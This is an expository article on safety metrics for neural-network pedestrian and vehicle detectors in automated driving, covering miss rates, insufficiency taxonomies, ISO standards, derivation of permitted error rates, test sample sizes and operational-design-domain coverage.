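# Safety metrics for neural-network perception in safety-critical systems

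## What the metrics are for and what the four classes measure

Engineers use safety metrics to find weaknesses in the neural networks that interpret a vehicle's sensor data, and later to argue that the remaining weaknesses are acceptable. Developers build these networks into perception components for cars, trains and aircraft. A perception component turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of detected objects. A network can score well on average and still fail every time in one particular circumstance, and nobody can discover that by reading its program code. Metrics help engineers find such failures before the vehicle meets that circumstance in traffic.

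One example is a pedestrian detector in a car, which receives a single image from the front camera and returns a box around each pedestrian, with a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each box. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) describes KI-Absicherung, a German research project on the safety of driving functions. Its use case was nearly the same task, finding pedestrians in single frames from a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

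### How a detector learns and how engineers score it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To set them, engineers collect images in which people or labelling tools have drawn a box around every pedestrian. Engineers treat these labels, called the ground truth, as correct. During training, an algorithm calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how much the network's boxes differ from the ground truth, and adjusts each weight slightly to lower it. After many passes through the images, the engineers freeze the weights and test the network on images they kept out of training.

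Scoring requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area that they cover. Suppose that the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and that the network draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The two share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the box is a hit. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) counts a misplaced box as a false alarm, just like a box around nothing. If no other box fits the pedestrian, a misplaced box therefore results in two errors, a false alarm and a miss.

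Take a handful of test images that contain five pedestrians, in which the detector draws six boxes. Sorted by confidence, they look like this:

| Box | Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | hit | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | hit | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | false alarm | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | hit | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | hit | 0.80 | 0.80 |
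| 6 | 0.30 | false alarm | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Precision is the share of boxes that are hits, here 4 of 6. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the detector found, 4 of 5, and the miss rate is the remainder, 1 of 5. All three depend on the confidence threshold below which the car ignores a box. At a threshold of 0.6, only the four highest-scoring boxes remain, so precision rises to 0.75, but the miss rate doubles to 0.4. A lower threshold finds more pedestrians but causes more unnecessary braking.

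Average precision condenses the whole table into one number. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the precision at each hit, with zero for every pedestrian the detector never found, divided by the number of pedestrians: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0) / 5 = 0.71. Benchmarks smooth the curve in slightly different ways, so the same boxes can give slightly different values. Average precision is useful for comparing detectors, but it covers all thresholds, and the car will use only one. Two detectors with equal average precision can have quite different miss rates at that threshold.

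Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is of little use here because almost every patch of a street image contains no pedestrian. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* warns that accuracy can mislead when one kind of case heavily outnumbers the other. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that IoU itself serves as the score for networks that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The railway example in Sahu and Carlan uses such a network to mark which pixels of a train's forward view belong to the track.

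A detector can have high recall and still fail systematically on one group. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of wheelchair users, who are rarer in traffic than people on foot and therefore rarer in the data. If a test set contains 980 people on foot and 20 wheelchair users, a detector that finds everyone on foot and misses every wheelchair user has a recall of 0.98. The failure shows only when someone computes recall for wheelchair users alone. A subset of test data that shares a property, such as this one, is called a slice.

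### Why there is no specification to test against

In conventional software, a tester can trace a requirement such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" to the lines of code that implement it. Nobody can write a rule over pixel values that defines what a pedestrian looks like, so a learned function has no equivalent lines to trace. Sahu and Carlan explain that a machine-learning component uses training data to approximate a target function rather than implementing specific requirements.

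Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, trace the problem to an earlier step, the description of the world. A car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions of place, weather, light and traffic in which it is designed to work. Engineers can describe an intersection by its lanes, signs and road users, then add lighting, colours and textures. They cannot continue down to single pixels, because the combinations become practically infinite. The data set supplies all the details that nobody specified. Abrecht and colleagues concede that this is also why the method is attractive, since it suits exactly those problems that people cannot specify. The drawback is that training leaves much undetermined, so two networks can perform equally well by their loss functions and have entirely different weaknesses.

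Inspecting the code more thoroughly does not help either. Civil aviation uses a strict code-testing criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision by itself. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) points out that applying this criterion to a network may produce exponentially many branches in the number of neurons, the network's elementary computing units. A neuron of the common type is either on or off for a given image, so a single layer of 256 such neurons has 2<sup>256</sup> on-off patterns, about 10<sup>77</sup>.

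Software testers classify defects by type, such as division by zero or array overflow. Sahu and Carlan look for an equivalent in machine learning and define defects by metrics. They count misses and false alarms as performance defects, and they consider a data set defective when it falls short of the target value for some data metric. On this view, a data defect exists only relative to a chosen metric and target, so a careless choice of either can leave a real weakness unrecorded.

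### From a weakness in the network to a dangerous manoeuvre

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), is the car industry's standard account of how such a weakness becomes dangerous. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, including random hardware failures. A system with no such faults can still behave hazardously because it cannot perceive its environment correctly, and ISO names machine learning as an area where this matters in particular. ISO 21448 therefore aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which can be important omissions from the specification or inadequate performance of the system as built.

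Abrecht and colleagues describe the causal chain. A *functional insufficiency* is a lasting weakness that may stay dormant for years until a *triggering condition*, some circumstance in the scene, activates it. The result is an *output insufficiency* (an output error), which may contribute to *hazardous behaviour* of the vehicle.

Suppose the pedestrian detector's training images include hardly any people in bulky costumes. This gap leaves the detector with an insufficiency, which harms no one on an ordinary day. During carnival, a person dressed as a bear walks into the road, and the detector draws no box. If nothing else in the car registers the person, the car does not brake. But a missed detection may cause no harm, for example if the person stays on the pavement or the lidar detects an obstacle in time. Abrecht and colleagues give a similar case with an unfamiliar road sign that orders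 drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also orders a stop, the output is wrong but the car behaves correctly.

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) make the same distinction in different terms in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (DNN stands for deep neural network, HAD for highly automated driving). An *error* is a measurable malfunction of the network, and a *failure* is a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as braking without cause. They add that an insufficiency is hard to detect because it appears only on the particular data that trigger it; a test without costumed pedestrians, for example, can't show whether the network would miss them.

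The chain is also why counting errors is not enough. Abrecht and colleagues argue that very different triggering conditions can lead to the same output error, depending on the underlying cause, and that each cause needs its own remedy. A missing box may result from low sun, an unfamiliar costume or careless labels, and it raises the miss rate by the same amount in each case.

One of their examples is a borderline case for ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. The triggering condition is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to mislead the network, and the network overlooks a stop sign as a result. The weakness that the patch exploits is still a property of the network, regardless of which document covers the attacker.

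### Five insufficiencies and fourteen concerns

Sämann and colleagues sort the weaknesses of networks into five kinds, according to where they show.

*Lack of generalisation* appears when the input distribution differs from that of the training data. The difference may lie inside the ODD, as with new fashions in clothing, or outside it, as when a network trained on European-looking cities is used in Asia. A camera in a new mounting position has a similar effect.

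*Lack of robustness* means that performance drops when something disturbs the input, such as dust, raindrops or insects on the lens, lost data packets, or adversarial patterns that a human would barely notice.

*Lack of explainability* means that nobody can state rigorously which features of an image led the network to output a bounding box, or which features it associates with a typical pedestrian.

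*Lack of plausibility* concerns the network's output, such as a detected pedestrian whose size or position is physically impossible. Sämann and colleagues also include high-confidence wrong predictions in this class.

*Lack of efficiency* covers computing time, number of operations and memory. It affects safety because a car's hardware is limited, and a network that uses all of it leaves no room for a backup network.

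They trace all five insufficiencies to two kinds of cause. They regard some causes as inherited from the technology and accept them as given. Others come from development, through the choice of data, network design, training or later processing, and engineers can influence these. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) adopts the same list while noting that the field has no common taxonomy. It also includes a threat analysis, which assesses what an attacker could do with each insufficiency. The analysis rates the risk as high for generalisation and robustness, and medium or low for the other three. These are expert ratings without measurements behind them, and they concern attacks, so they are a weak guide to which insufficiency will cause the most accidents in ordinary traffic.

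Sämann and colleagues claim that their five categories cover the insufficiencies of networks comprehensively. That may be true of the network itself, but many problems can also arise outside it. Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen *safety concerns*, grouped by four sources of insufficiencies. The examples in the right-hand column apply these concerns to the pedestrian detector.

| Source | Safety concern | In the pedestrian detector |
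|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | Nobody can list every combination of light, clothing and street. |
| | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | A finite data set omits some combinations, above all rare ones. |
| | Distributional shift over time | Electric scooters appear on the streets; the camera ages. |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Nearly identical frames of one video end up in both training and test data. |
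| | Insufficient labelling quality | Missing or misplaced boxes distort both training and scoring. |
| | Susceptibility to data biases | Wheelchair users are scarce in the data, and their detection suffers. |
| | Domain mismatch | The training images come from another camera, another region or a simulator. |
| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | Training against adversarial patterns lowers performance on ordinary images. |
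| | Uncertainty quantification challenges | Boxes with confidence 0.9 are right far less often than nine times in ten. |
| | Brittleness | A box flickers from frame to frame although the scene hardly changes. |
| | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot reconstruct why a box is missing. |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | What the engineers want, what they write down and what training produces differ. |
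| | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | A distant pedestrian counts as much as one directly in front of the car. |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | The test data hold too few rare cases to show how the detector responds to them. |

An earlier version from 2020 listed nine concerns, and the enlarged list draws heavily on comments from practising engineers. It covers networks trained for perception tasks by supervised learning, but excludes systems in which a single network handles everything from camera input to steering.

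The two lists partly overlap. Brittleness is close to lack of robustness, and incomprehensibility to lack of explainability. Leakage has no counterpart among the five because it is a flaw in the measurement, not a weakness of the network. It makes the results too favourable, which is arguably worse than a network weakness because engineers then trust a figure that means little. Efficiency is among the five but has no entry of its own in the longer list. Abrecht and colleagues instead treat computing time as another property to evaluate, reasoning that a late prediction can do the same harm as a false one. The longer list is more useful for choosing metrics because it covers data sets and test procedures as well as the network. It has also influenced ISO/PAS 8800, a later specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

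### The four classes and what each one requires

Metrics for these problems fall into four classes according to what has to exist before anyone can compute them.

**Data-based metrics** need only the data sets and their labels. Cheng and colleagues, for example, propose a scenario coverage metric. Engineers list the conditions that matter, such as three kinds of weather, three road surfaces, and straight or curved roads, and count all pairs of values from different conditions, which gives 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. Each image covers three pairs. Two images with no values in common cover six, for a coverage of 6/21, or 0.29. Labeling every image for weather, surface and road shape takes considerable effort, but the calculation doesn't need a network, so it can guide data collection from the first week. The metric can reveal gaps in the data, but not whether they will lead to errors.

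**Architecture-based metrics** measure a design's computing time, redundancy and tolerance of hardware faults. Computing time matters because a car at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second that a detector might need for one image. Engineers can count a network's operations and weights from its layout, before any training. To measure its computing time, they also need the computer that will be used in the car, since a laboratory workstation would give a different figure. These metrics don't measure whether the detector puts its boxes in the right place.

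**Network-based metrics** require a trained network and access to its internals. They use its weights, activations (the values its neurons take for a given image), gradients (which indicate how strongly an output reacts to small changes) or confidence values. One example from Cheng and colleagues is the neuron activation pattern metric, which assumes that images of the same scenario should activate a similar number of neurons in a given layer. Engineers group the images by that number, find the largest group, and compute the share of images outside it and its immediate neighbours. If 14 of 200 images of pedestrians at dusk fall outside, the value is 0.07, and someone should look at those 14. The calculation needs no ground-truth boxes, but a carmaker that buys its detector ready-made cannot assume the supplier will give it access to the network's internals.

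**Test-based metrics** compare the network's outputs on chosen test inputs with ground truth or with its own undisturbed outputs. The miss rate of 1 in 5 in the example above is one such metric. These metrics require a trained network that runs, suitable test images and, in most cases, reliable labels, but they don't require access to the network's internals.

The four classes overlap somewhat. For example, calibration is the agreement between a network's reported confidence and how often it is right. It counts as network-based because it examines confidence values, but computing it requires ground truth.

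Data-based metrics measure the conditions in the causal chain that lead to insufficiencies, and network-based metrics measure signs of the insufficiencies themselves. Test-based metrics count the output errors. Architecture-based metrics show whether an output arrives in time and whether a second channel is available when the first one fails. None of them directly measures hazardous behaviour, which also depends on the rest of the vehicle and the traffic around it.

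Sämann and colleagues also classify metrics largely by the input they require, but their four groups are different. Their *prediction quality metrics* compare predictions with ground truth, their *efficiency metrics* measure running time and size, and their *data metrics* assess the data sets. They reserve the name *safety metrics* for calculations that use the network's internal structure, such as maps of the image regions that influenced a prediction. The name is unfortunate, because a miss rate for pedestrians directly in front of the car is at least as relevant to safety. They also wrote in 2020 that they knew of no solid approach to measuring how well data cover the input space, although Cheng and colleagues had published their coverage metric two years earlier.

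Cheng and colleagues sort metrics by the quality each is meant to reflect: robustness, interpretability, completeness of the training data, or correctness. One metric may reflect several of these. A third way to sort metrics is by phase of the work. *nn-dependability-kit* (2018), which describes a software toolbox for such measurements, arranges them by stage of the product's life, from data preparation to operation on the road.

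The neuron activation pattern metric can fall under very different labels, even though its formula stays the same. Cheng and colleagues assign it to robustness, completeness and interpretability together. Under Sämann and colleagues' definition, it would be a safety metric because it uses information from inside the network. Sahu and Carlan list it as a data quality metric because they use it to find which kinds of image a test set lacks. Anyone comparing two suppliers' safety cases (structured arguments that their systems are acceptably safe for a stated use) has to compare the formulas and inputs, since the category names will not match.

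## Deciding what to measure and how good is good enough

Before computing any of these metrics, engineers have to decide which ones matter for their vehicle and what value each must reach. Both decisions start with what the whole vehicle is meant to do. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may be good enough for a parking aid but far too poor for a car that drives itself through a city.

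### From hazards to safety goals

The car industry's usual method is the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262. Engineers list what the vehicle might wrongly do and rate each hazardous event by severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the error matters), and controllability (whether a driver or someone else can still prevent the harm). These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers also set a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path".

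Pavlitska and colleagues apply this method to the five insufficiencies for a camera-based perception module in a car that drives itself at least under limited conditions. Their analysis ends with the safety goals, so the last column below is not from their paper.

| Insufficiency | Hazard | Safety goal | Metrics the goal calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | The car fails to detect an object in unseen conditions and hits it. | Reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios | Coverage of the ODD by the data; miss rate per slice |
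| Lack of robustness | A crafted input causes a misclassification or a miss. | Resistance to manipulated inputs or surroundings | Miss rate on disturbed images |
| Lack of efficiency | Perception responds too late for the car to brake or steer. | Results within safety-critical deadlines | Longest computing time on the car's own computer |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers cannot debug the network, and failure modes stay hidden. | Perception failures that engineers can monitor and trace | Checks of which image regions the network relied on |
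| Lack of plausibility | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre. | Plausibility checks on all outputs | False alarms; share of boxes with an impossible size or position |

They rate a missed object in unseen conditions as potentially fatal and link its exposure to adverse driving conditions. They assign C3, the worst controllability class, to late perception, hidden failure modes and crafted inputs. They assign C2 to implausible outputs because a driver may be able to regain control. They conclude, as in their threat analysis, that robustness and generalisation come first, and they consider lack of explainability not directly hazardous.

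For the pedestrian detector, miss rates on slices and on disturbed images rank first. Computing time ranks just below them because no driver can compensate for a late detection. Explainability metrics help find the causes of errors but hardly need their own vehicle-level target.

This ranking is only a starting point, and a team should redo the ratings for its own vehicle and ODD. Like the threat ratings, they are expert judgements. The C2 rating for implausible outputs assumes the car has a driver, but the C3 rating for crafted inputs assumes it doesn't. The robustness hazard also covers only attacks, so it leaves out problems such as rain on the lens.

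### From an accident rate to a permitted miss rate

Ratings set priorities but do not provide numerical requirements. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives such requirements for motorway driving, where the objects to detect are other vehicles. It starts from a tolerable accident rate for the whole car of 6.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, or about one accident in 1.5 million hours. An earlier dissertation calculated this figure from US accident rates and arrived at 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for German motorways. Using the German figure would make the error budget about four and a half times smaller.

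They write the accident rate λ as a sum over all the errors that can occur:

λ = Σ p<sub>PL</sub> × p<sub>E|PL</sub> × p<sub>C|E</sub> × p<sub>S|C</sub>

Here, p<sub>PL</sub> is the rate of a performance limitation, their term for an error such as a missed object. The other factors are the probabilities that the error falls in a scene where it can lead to a hazardous event, that nobody can then control the situation, and that harm of the given severity follows. Simple addition treats the errors as mutually exclusive, which can overstate the total risk but not understate it.

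Engineers can also solve the formula for the miss rate. Suppose that a carmaker tolerates one fatal pedestrian accident in 10 million hours, or 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. Suppose that one missed pedestrian in 100 is in the car's path, that nobody can prevent a collision in half of those cases, and that one in five of the collisions is fatal. The car may then miss 10<sup>−7</sup> / (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 10<sup>−4</sup> pedestrians per hour, or one in 10,000 hours. These inputs are invented, and a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold.

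Yu and colleagues assume that planning and braking add negligible risk, because engineers can verify those modules thoroughly in simulation. They also leave out false alarms, which they expect to cause few collisions. They therefore assign the entire risk budget to missed vehicles, so the resulting limits are too loose for any car whose other parts also fail.

Next, Yu and colleagues need a model of how the car drives, because a more cautious car can tolerate worse perception. They tried three models on 334 recorded manoeuvres in which a vehicle cuts in ahead on a Chinese motorway. The model of a competent and careful human driver collided in three manoeuvres, and the other two models had no collisions. Yu and colleagues chose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the minimum safe distance between vehicles.

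Yu and colleagues use RSS to calculate how wrong a measured position may be. If a car at 130 km/h follows another at 80 km/h, the model assumes that the front car brakes at 6 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² for a reaction time of 0.75 seconds before it also brakes at 6 m/s². The rear car then needs 150.6 metres to stop and the front car 41.2 metres, so the safe distance is 109.4 metres. If perception places the front car 17 metres too far away, the rear car reaches it when it still needs 17 metres to stop. It is then travelling at √(2 × 6 × 17) = 14.3 m/s, or about 51 km/h. Yu and colleagues accept a speed difference of 50 km/h in a collision, and their simulation accordingly gives 17 metres as the largest permitted position error. From this they derive a largest permitted speed error of about 10 km/h.

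Neither limit suits a pedestrian detector, because car occupants have a good chance of surviving an impact that would kill many pedestrians. If the limit for hitting a pedestrian were 10 km/h, the maximum allowable error from the same braking formula would be only 0.64 metres.

For missed vehicles, Yu and colleagues divide the road ahead into bands of 25 metres. They took recorded pairs of vehicles, made the rear one blind to the front one for a set time, and counted the simulated collisions in each band. The permitted miss rate times the collision probability, added up over all bands, has to stay within 6.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. Many combinations satisfy this condition, so they chose the one that needs the least testing. For one second of blindness, they obtained the following limits:

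| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour | One miss in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 197,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 170,000 hours |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 38,000 hours |
| 75–100 m | 8.23 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 12,000 hours |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 4,800 hours |
| 125–150 m | 4.65 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2,200 hours |
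| 150–175 m | 7.48 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1,300 hours |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 640 hours |

The riskiest band in the simulations was 25 to 50 metres, but the nearest band has the strictest limit, probably because Yu and colleagues require the permitted rate to rise with distance. The more useful result is that a miss at close range uses up about 300 times as much of the allowance as one at the farthest range.

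### From hours to pedestrians and frames

Engineers have to convert the target because a test on images does not measure misses per hour. If the car passes 20 pedestrians an hour, the invented target of 10<sup>−4</sup> misses per hour becomes 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> misses per pedestrian, or one in 200,000. Converting from pedestrians to video frames is harder, and two published examples have problems at that step.

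Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a stop-sign detector. He begins with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. He notes that the car sees each sign in many frames, so its designers can specify how many detections it needs to respond safely. He then requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path. But he shows no calculation linking the permitted number of missed signs to the 95% figure.

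Detectors with the same per-frame miss rate can differ greatly in how many pedestrians they miss entirely. If 100 pedestrians are each visible for one second, at 30 frames per second, before the last moment at which braking helps, one detector might miss one or two frames of every pedestrian, which software that tracks objects over time can easily fill in. Another might detect 95 pedestrians in every frame and never detect the other five. Both would miss about 5% of frames.

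The target should limit the share of pedestrians whom the car has not reliably detected by the time it has to brake, rather than the per-frame miss rate. This share can't be calculated by multiplying per-frame rates as if misses were independent. At a 5% miss rate, that would put the chance of missing a pedestrian in 30 successive frames at 0.05<sup>30</sup>, or less than 1 in 10<sup>39</sup>. This estimate is far too low, because a costume that defeats the detector in one frame will very likely defeat it in the next.

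Yu and colleagues have the same difficulty when they check their method on a tracking algorithm. The limit for the 25–50 metre band is 5.87 × 10<sup>−6</sup> misses *per hour*. They report that the algorithm missed 1.38 × 10<sup>−4</sup> of all *frames* and conclude that it meets the requirement. At ten frames per second, that is about five missed frames per hour. Several missed frames may belong to one missed vehicle, so the two figures are not directly comparable, and the check doesn't show that the algorithm meets the requirement.

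### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose that a detector's true miss rate is p and that the test cases are independent. The probability that it passes n cases without a miss is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To claim a miss rate of at most p with confidence C, engineers need enough cases to push this probability down to 1 − C:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or 2,995, test cases without a miss. For 1 in 1,000,000, it takes about 3 million. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed is three times the denominator of the miss rate, so the hypothetical target of one missed pedestrian in 200,000 would take about 600,000 pedestrians.

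The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector with a true miss rate above 1 in 1,000 would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. A single observed miss raises the requirement to about 4,740 cases. The calculation assumes one attempt with a finished network. A team that retrains after every miss and repeats the test on the same images will eventually reach zero misses by fitting the network to those images.

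Thirty frames of one pedestrian provide less evidence than single frames of thirty different pedestrians, because they share the same person, clothing, street and light. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent cases they are equivalent to. If each pedestrian appears in m frames and the results for frames of the same pedestrian have a correlation of r, engineers divide the total number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 100 pedestrians, 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames count as 3,000 / 27.1, or about 111 independent cases. A perfect score on them supports a claimed miss rate of at most 2.7%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 frames were independent.

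Different pedestrians can also be dependent cases if the camera car filmed them on one street in one afternoon. It may then be safest to count recording sessions instead. The 1,000 test runs in the check by Yu and colleagues used altered detections from the same six video sequences, so they provide little evidence about a seventh. Even fully independent cases support claims only about the conditions engineers sampled, and results from daytime pedestrians provide no evidence about performance at night.

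### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The car industry's guidance on such targets is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full International Standard. One subclause covers "metrics, measurements and threshold design", another covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and an informative (non-binding) annex covers typical performance metrics.

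Hawkins lists many of the binding requirements. Developers have to trace each refined safety requirement to a requirement on the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of insufficiencies. They must justify why the refined requirements are reasonable and give every test case a pass/fail criterion. If the system meets a requirement only in part of its input space, they have to report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. For example, they would have to report it if the pedestrian detector's miss rate were acceptable by day but not at night.

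ISO/PAS 8800 does not set thresholds, so each project has to argue for its own. ISO states in the introduction that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. The document also leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards and does not go into specific methods such as deep neural networks. Two suppliers can therefore both follow it and work to quite different miss rates.

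ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, but the 2024 edition remains the published one for now. ISO later abandoned a plan to replace it with a two-part specification, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 is for definitions and concepts, and Part 2 is for general requirements. Part 2 is meant to apply to any AI technology, and later parts can refine it for machine learning, so binding rules on metrics for neural networks probably won't come soon. The German standards institute DIN also lists an ISO technical report on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, begun in June 2026, and a companion on the *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

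### How target setting goes wrong

Each project sets its own thresholds, and those borrowed from benchmarks can be too lenient. Hawkins combines his limits on missed signs, false detections and position errors into one requirement, a mean average precision (average precision averaged over the object classes) of at least 0.90. A detector that finds 90 of 100 signs and raises no false alarms scores 0.90 on the simplest form of average precision. But it misses 10% of the signs, twice as many as his limit allows. Hawkins says that engineers must justify the threshold against all three limits, and 0.90 fails the one on missed signs.

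Thresholds for IoU have a similar problem. If the box around a pedestrian is a tenth too short, its IoU is 0.9 at any distance, well above the common threshold of 0.5. If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, it places the pedestrian a ninth too far away. That error is 2 metres for someone 18 metres ahead and 8 metres for someone 72 metres ahead.

Deriving a target from accident rates avoids borrowed thresholds but can produce a requirement too strict to test with any data set. To confirm 5.87 × 10<sup>−6</sup> misses per hour with 95% confidence, a carmaker would need about 510,000 hours of driving without a miss, or 58 years for one car driving day and night. Testing every combination of conditions separately is also hard. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations.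 Showing a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in each of them would take more than 5 million independent cases.

A team in this position can restrict the ODD. Hawkins mentions renegotiating the requirements so that the system only has to work up to a certain level of fog. The team can also add a second sensor, or make a weaker claim from testing and combine it with other evidence in the safety case. Counting frames as cases without saying so makes the number look reachable but doesn't reduce the risk.

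A test large enough to support a claim about the average miss rate may be too small to support the same claim about a subgroup. Suppose a detector finds all 2,995 pedestrians in a test, and 60 of them (2%) use wheelchairs. The overall miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For wheelchair users alone, the upper bound at the same confidence is 4.9%, or about 1 in 20. Weighting each miss by the danger it causes makes an average more relevant to safety, but it doesn't tighten the bound for wheelchair users, because the test still includes only 60 of them.

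## Measuring the training and test data

An insufficiency stays hidden until something triggers it, so engineers examine both the training and the test data before they trust any miss rate. They usually start with coverage, which measures how much of the ODD the images represent.

### Covering the operational design domain

Ideally, a data set would include every combination of conditions in the ODD, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives an example with 20 conditions of three values each, which makes 3<sup>20</sup> = 3,486,784,401 combinations and would take 110 years to photograph at one combination per second.

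The scenario coverage metric, also called pairwise or 2-projection coverage, requires only that each pair of values from different conditions appear in at least one image. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, each with nine combinations of values, so the images need to cover only 1,710 combinations.

The small example with three weathers, three road surfaces and two road shapes has 21 cells, which fill up as follows when Cheng and colleagues add a third image to the first two:

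| Image | Weather and surface (9 cells) | Weather and shape (6 cells) | Surface and shape (6 cells) | Filled so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, stone, straight | sunny–stone | sunny–straight | stone–straight | 3 of 21 |
| Rainy, tarmac, curvy | rainy–tarmac | rainy–curvy | tarmac–curvy | 6 of 21 |
| Cloudy, mud, curvy | cloudy–mud | cloudy–curvy | mud–curvy | 9 of 21 |

The third image raises coverage from 0.29 to 0.43 because all three of its pairs are new. An image of a straight tarmac road in the rain would have added only two pairs, and another curvy one would have added none. Nine carefully selected images can fill all 21 cells, whereas covering every full combination would take 18.

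Software can also identify which image to collect next. *nn-dependability-kit* describes six photographs from a German motorway, labelled by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface. They cover 6 of the 72 possible combinations of all five labels (8%), but 32 of the 57 possible pairs of label values (56%). The tool recommends adding an image of a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night, taken from the inner lane, which would cover seven more pairs. A team can then look for that scene instead of driving more kilometres and hoping for variety.

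A filled cell may hold a single image, which is a weak basis for training or testing. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka therefore let engineers give each value a weight. The weights of the two values in a cell, multiplied together, determine how many images the cell needs:

coverage = Σ min(n<sub>c</sub>, w<sub>c</sub>) / Σ w<sub>c</sub>

Here, n<sub>c</sub> is the number of images in cell c, and w<sub>c</sub> is the number required. If "night" has a weight of 5 and "wheelchair user" a weight of 10, the cell for wheelchair users at night needs 50 images. If it has 100, only 50 count, so a surplus in one cell can't make up for a shortage in another.

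The formula also leaves out impossible cells. In a trial with a detector for the car ahead, Cheng and colleagues used six conditions with 70 pairs of values. One pair was impossible because a car can't drive in the second lane of a single-lane road, which left 69 cells to fill. They started with five images, and their tool generated six more with a driving simulator. These 11 images filled all 69 cells. Since 11 images are far too few to test a safety-critical detector, full pairwise coverage with weights of 1 is at best a minimum requirement for variety.

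### Labelling the conditions automatically

Measuring coverage requires labelling every image for every condition, which is slow to do by hand. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could do this labelling instead. They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 ODD elements such as lane markings, weather and damaged signs.

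The result depended heavily on the prompt. Given the whole list at once, GPT-4o recognised the labelled element in 40% of the images. Splitting the list among five prompts, each for one kind of element, raised this to 59%, and asking for short reasoning steps raised it to 73%. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered the baseline result to 36%. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as GPT-4o with the best prompt, while the smaller open model Molmo-72B reached only 45%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so automatic labelling can probably do better now.

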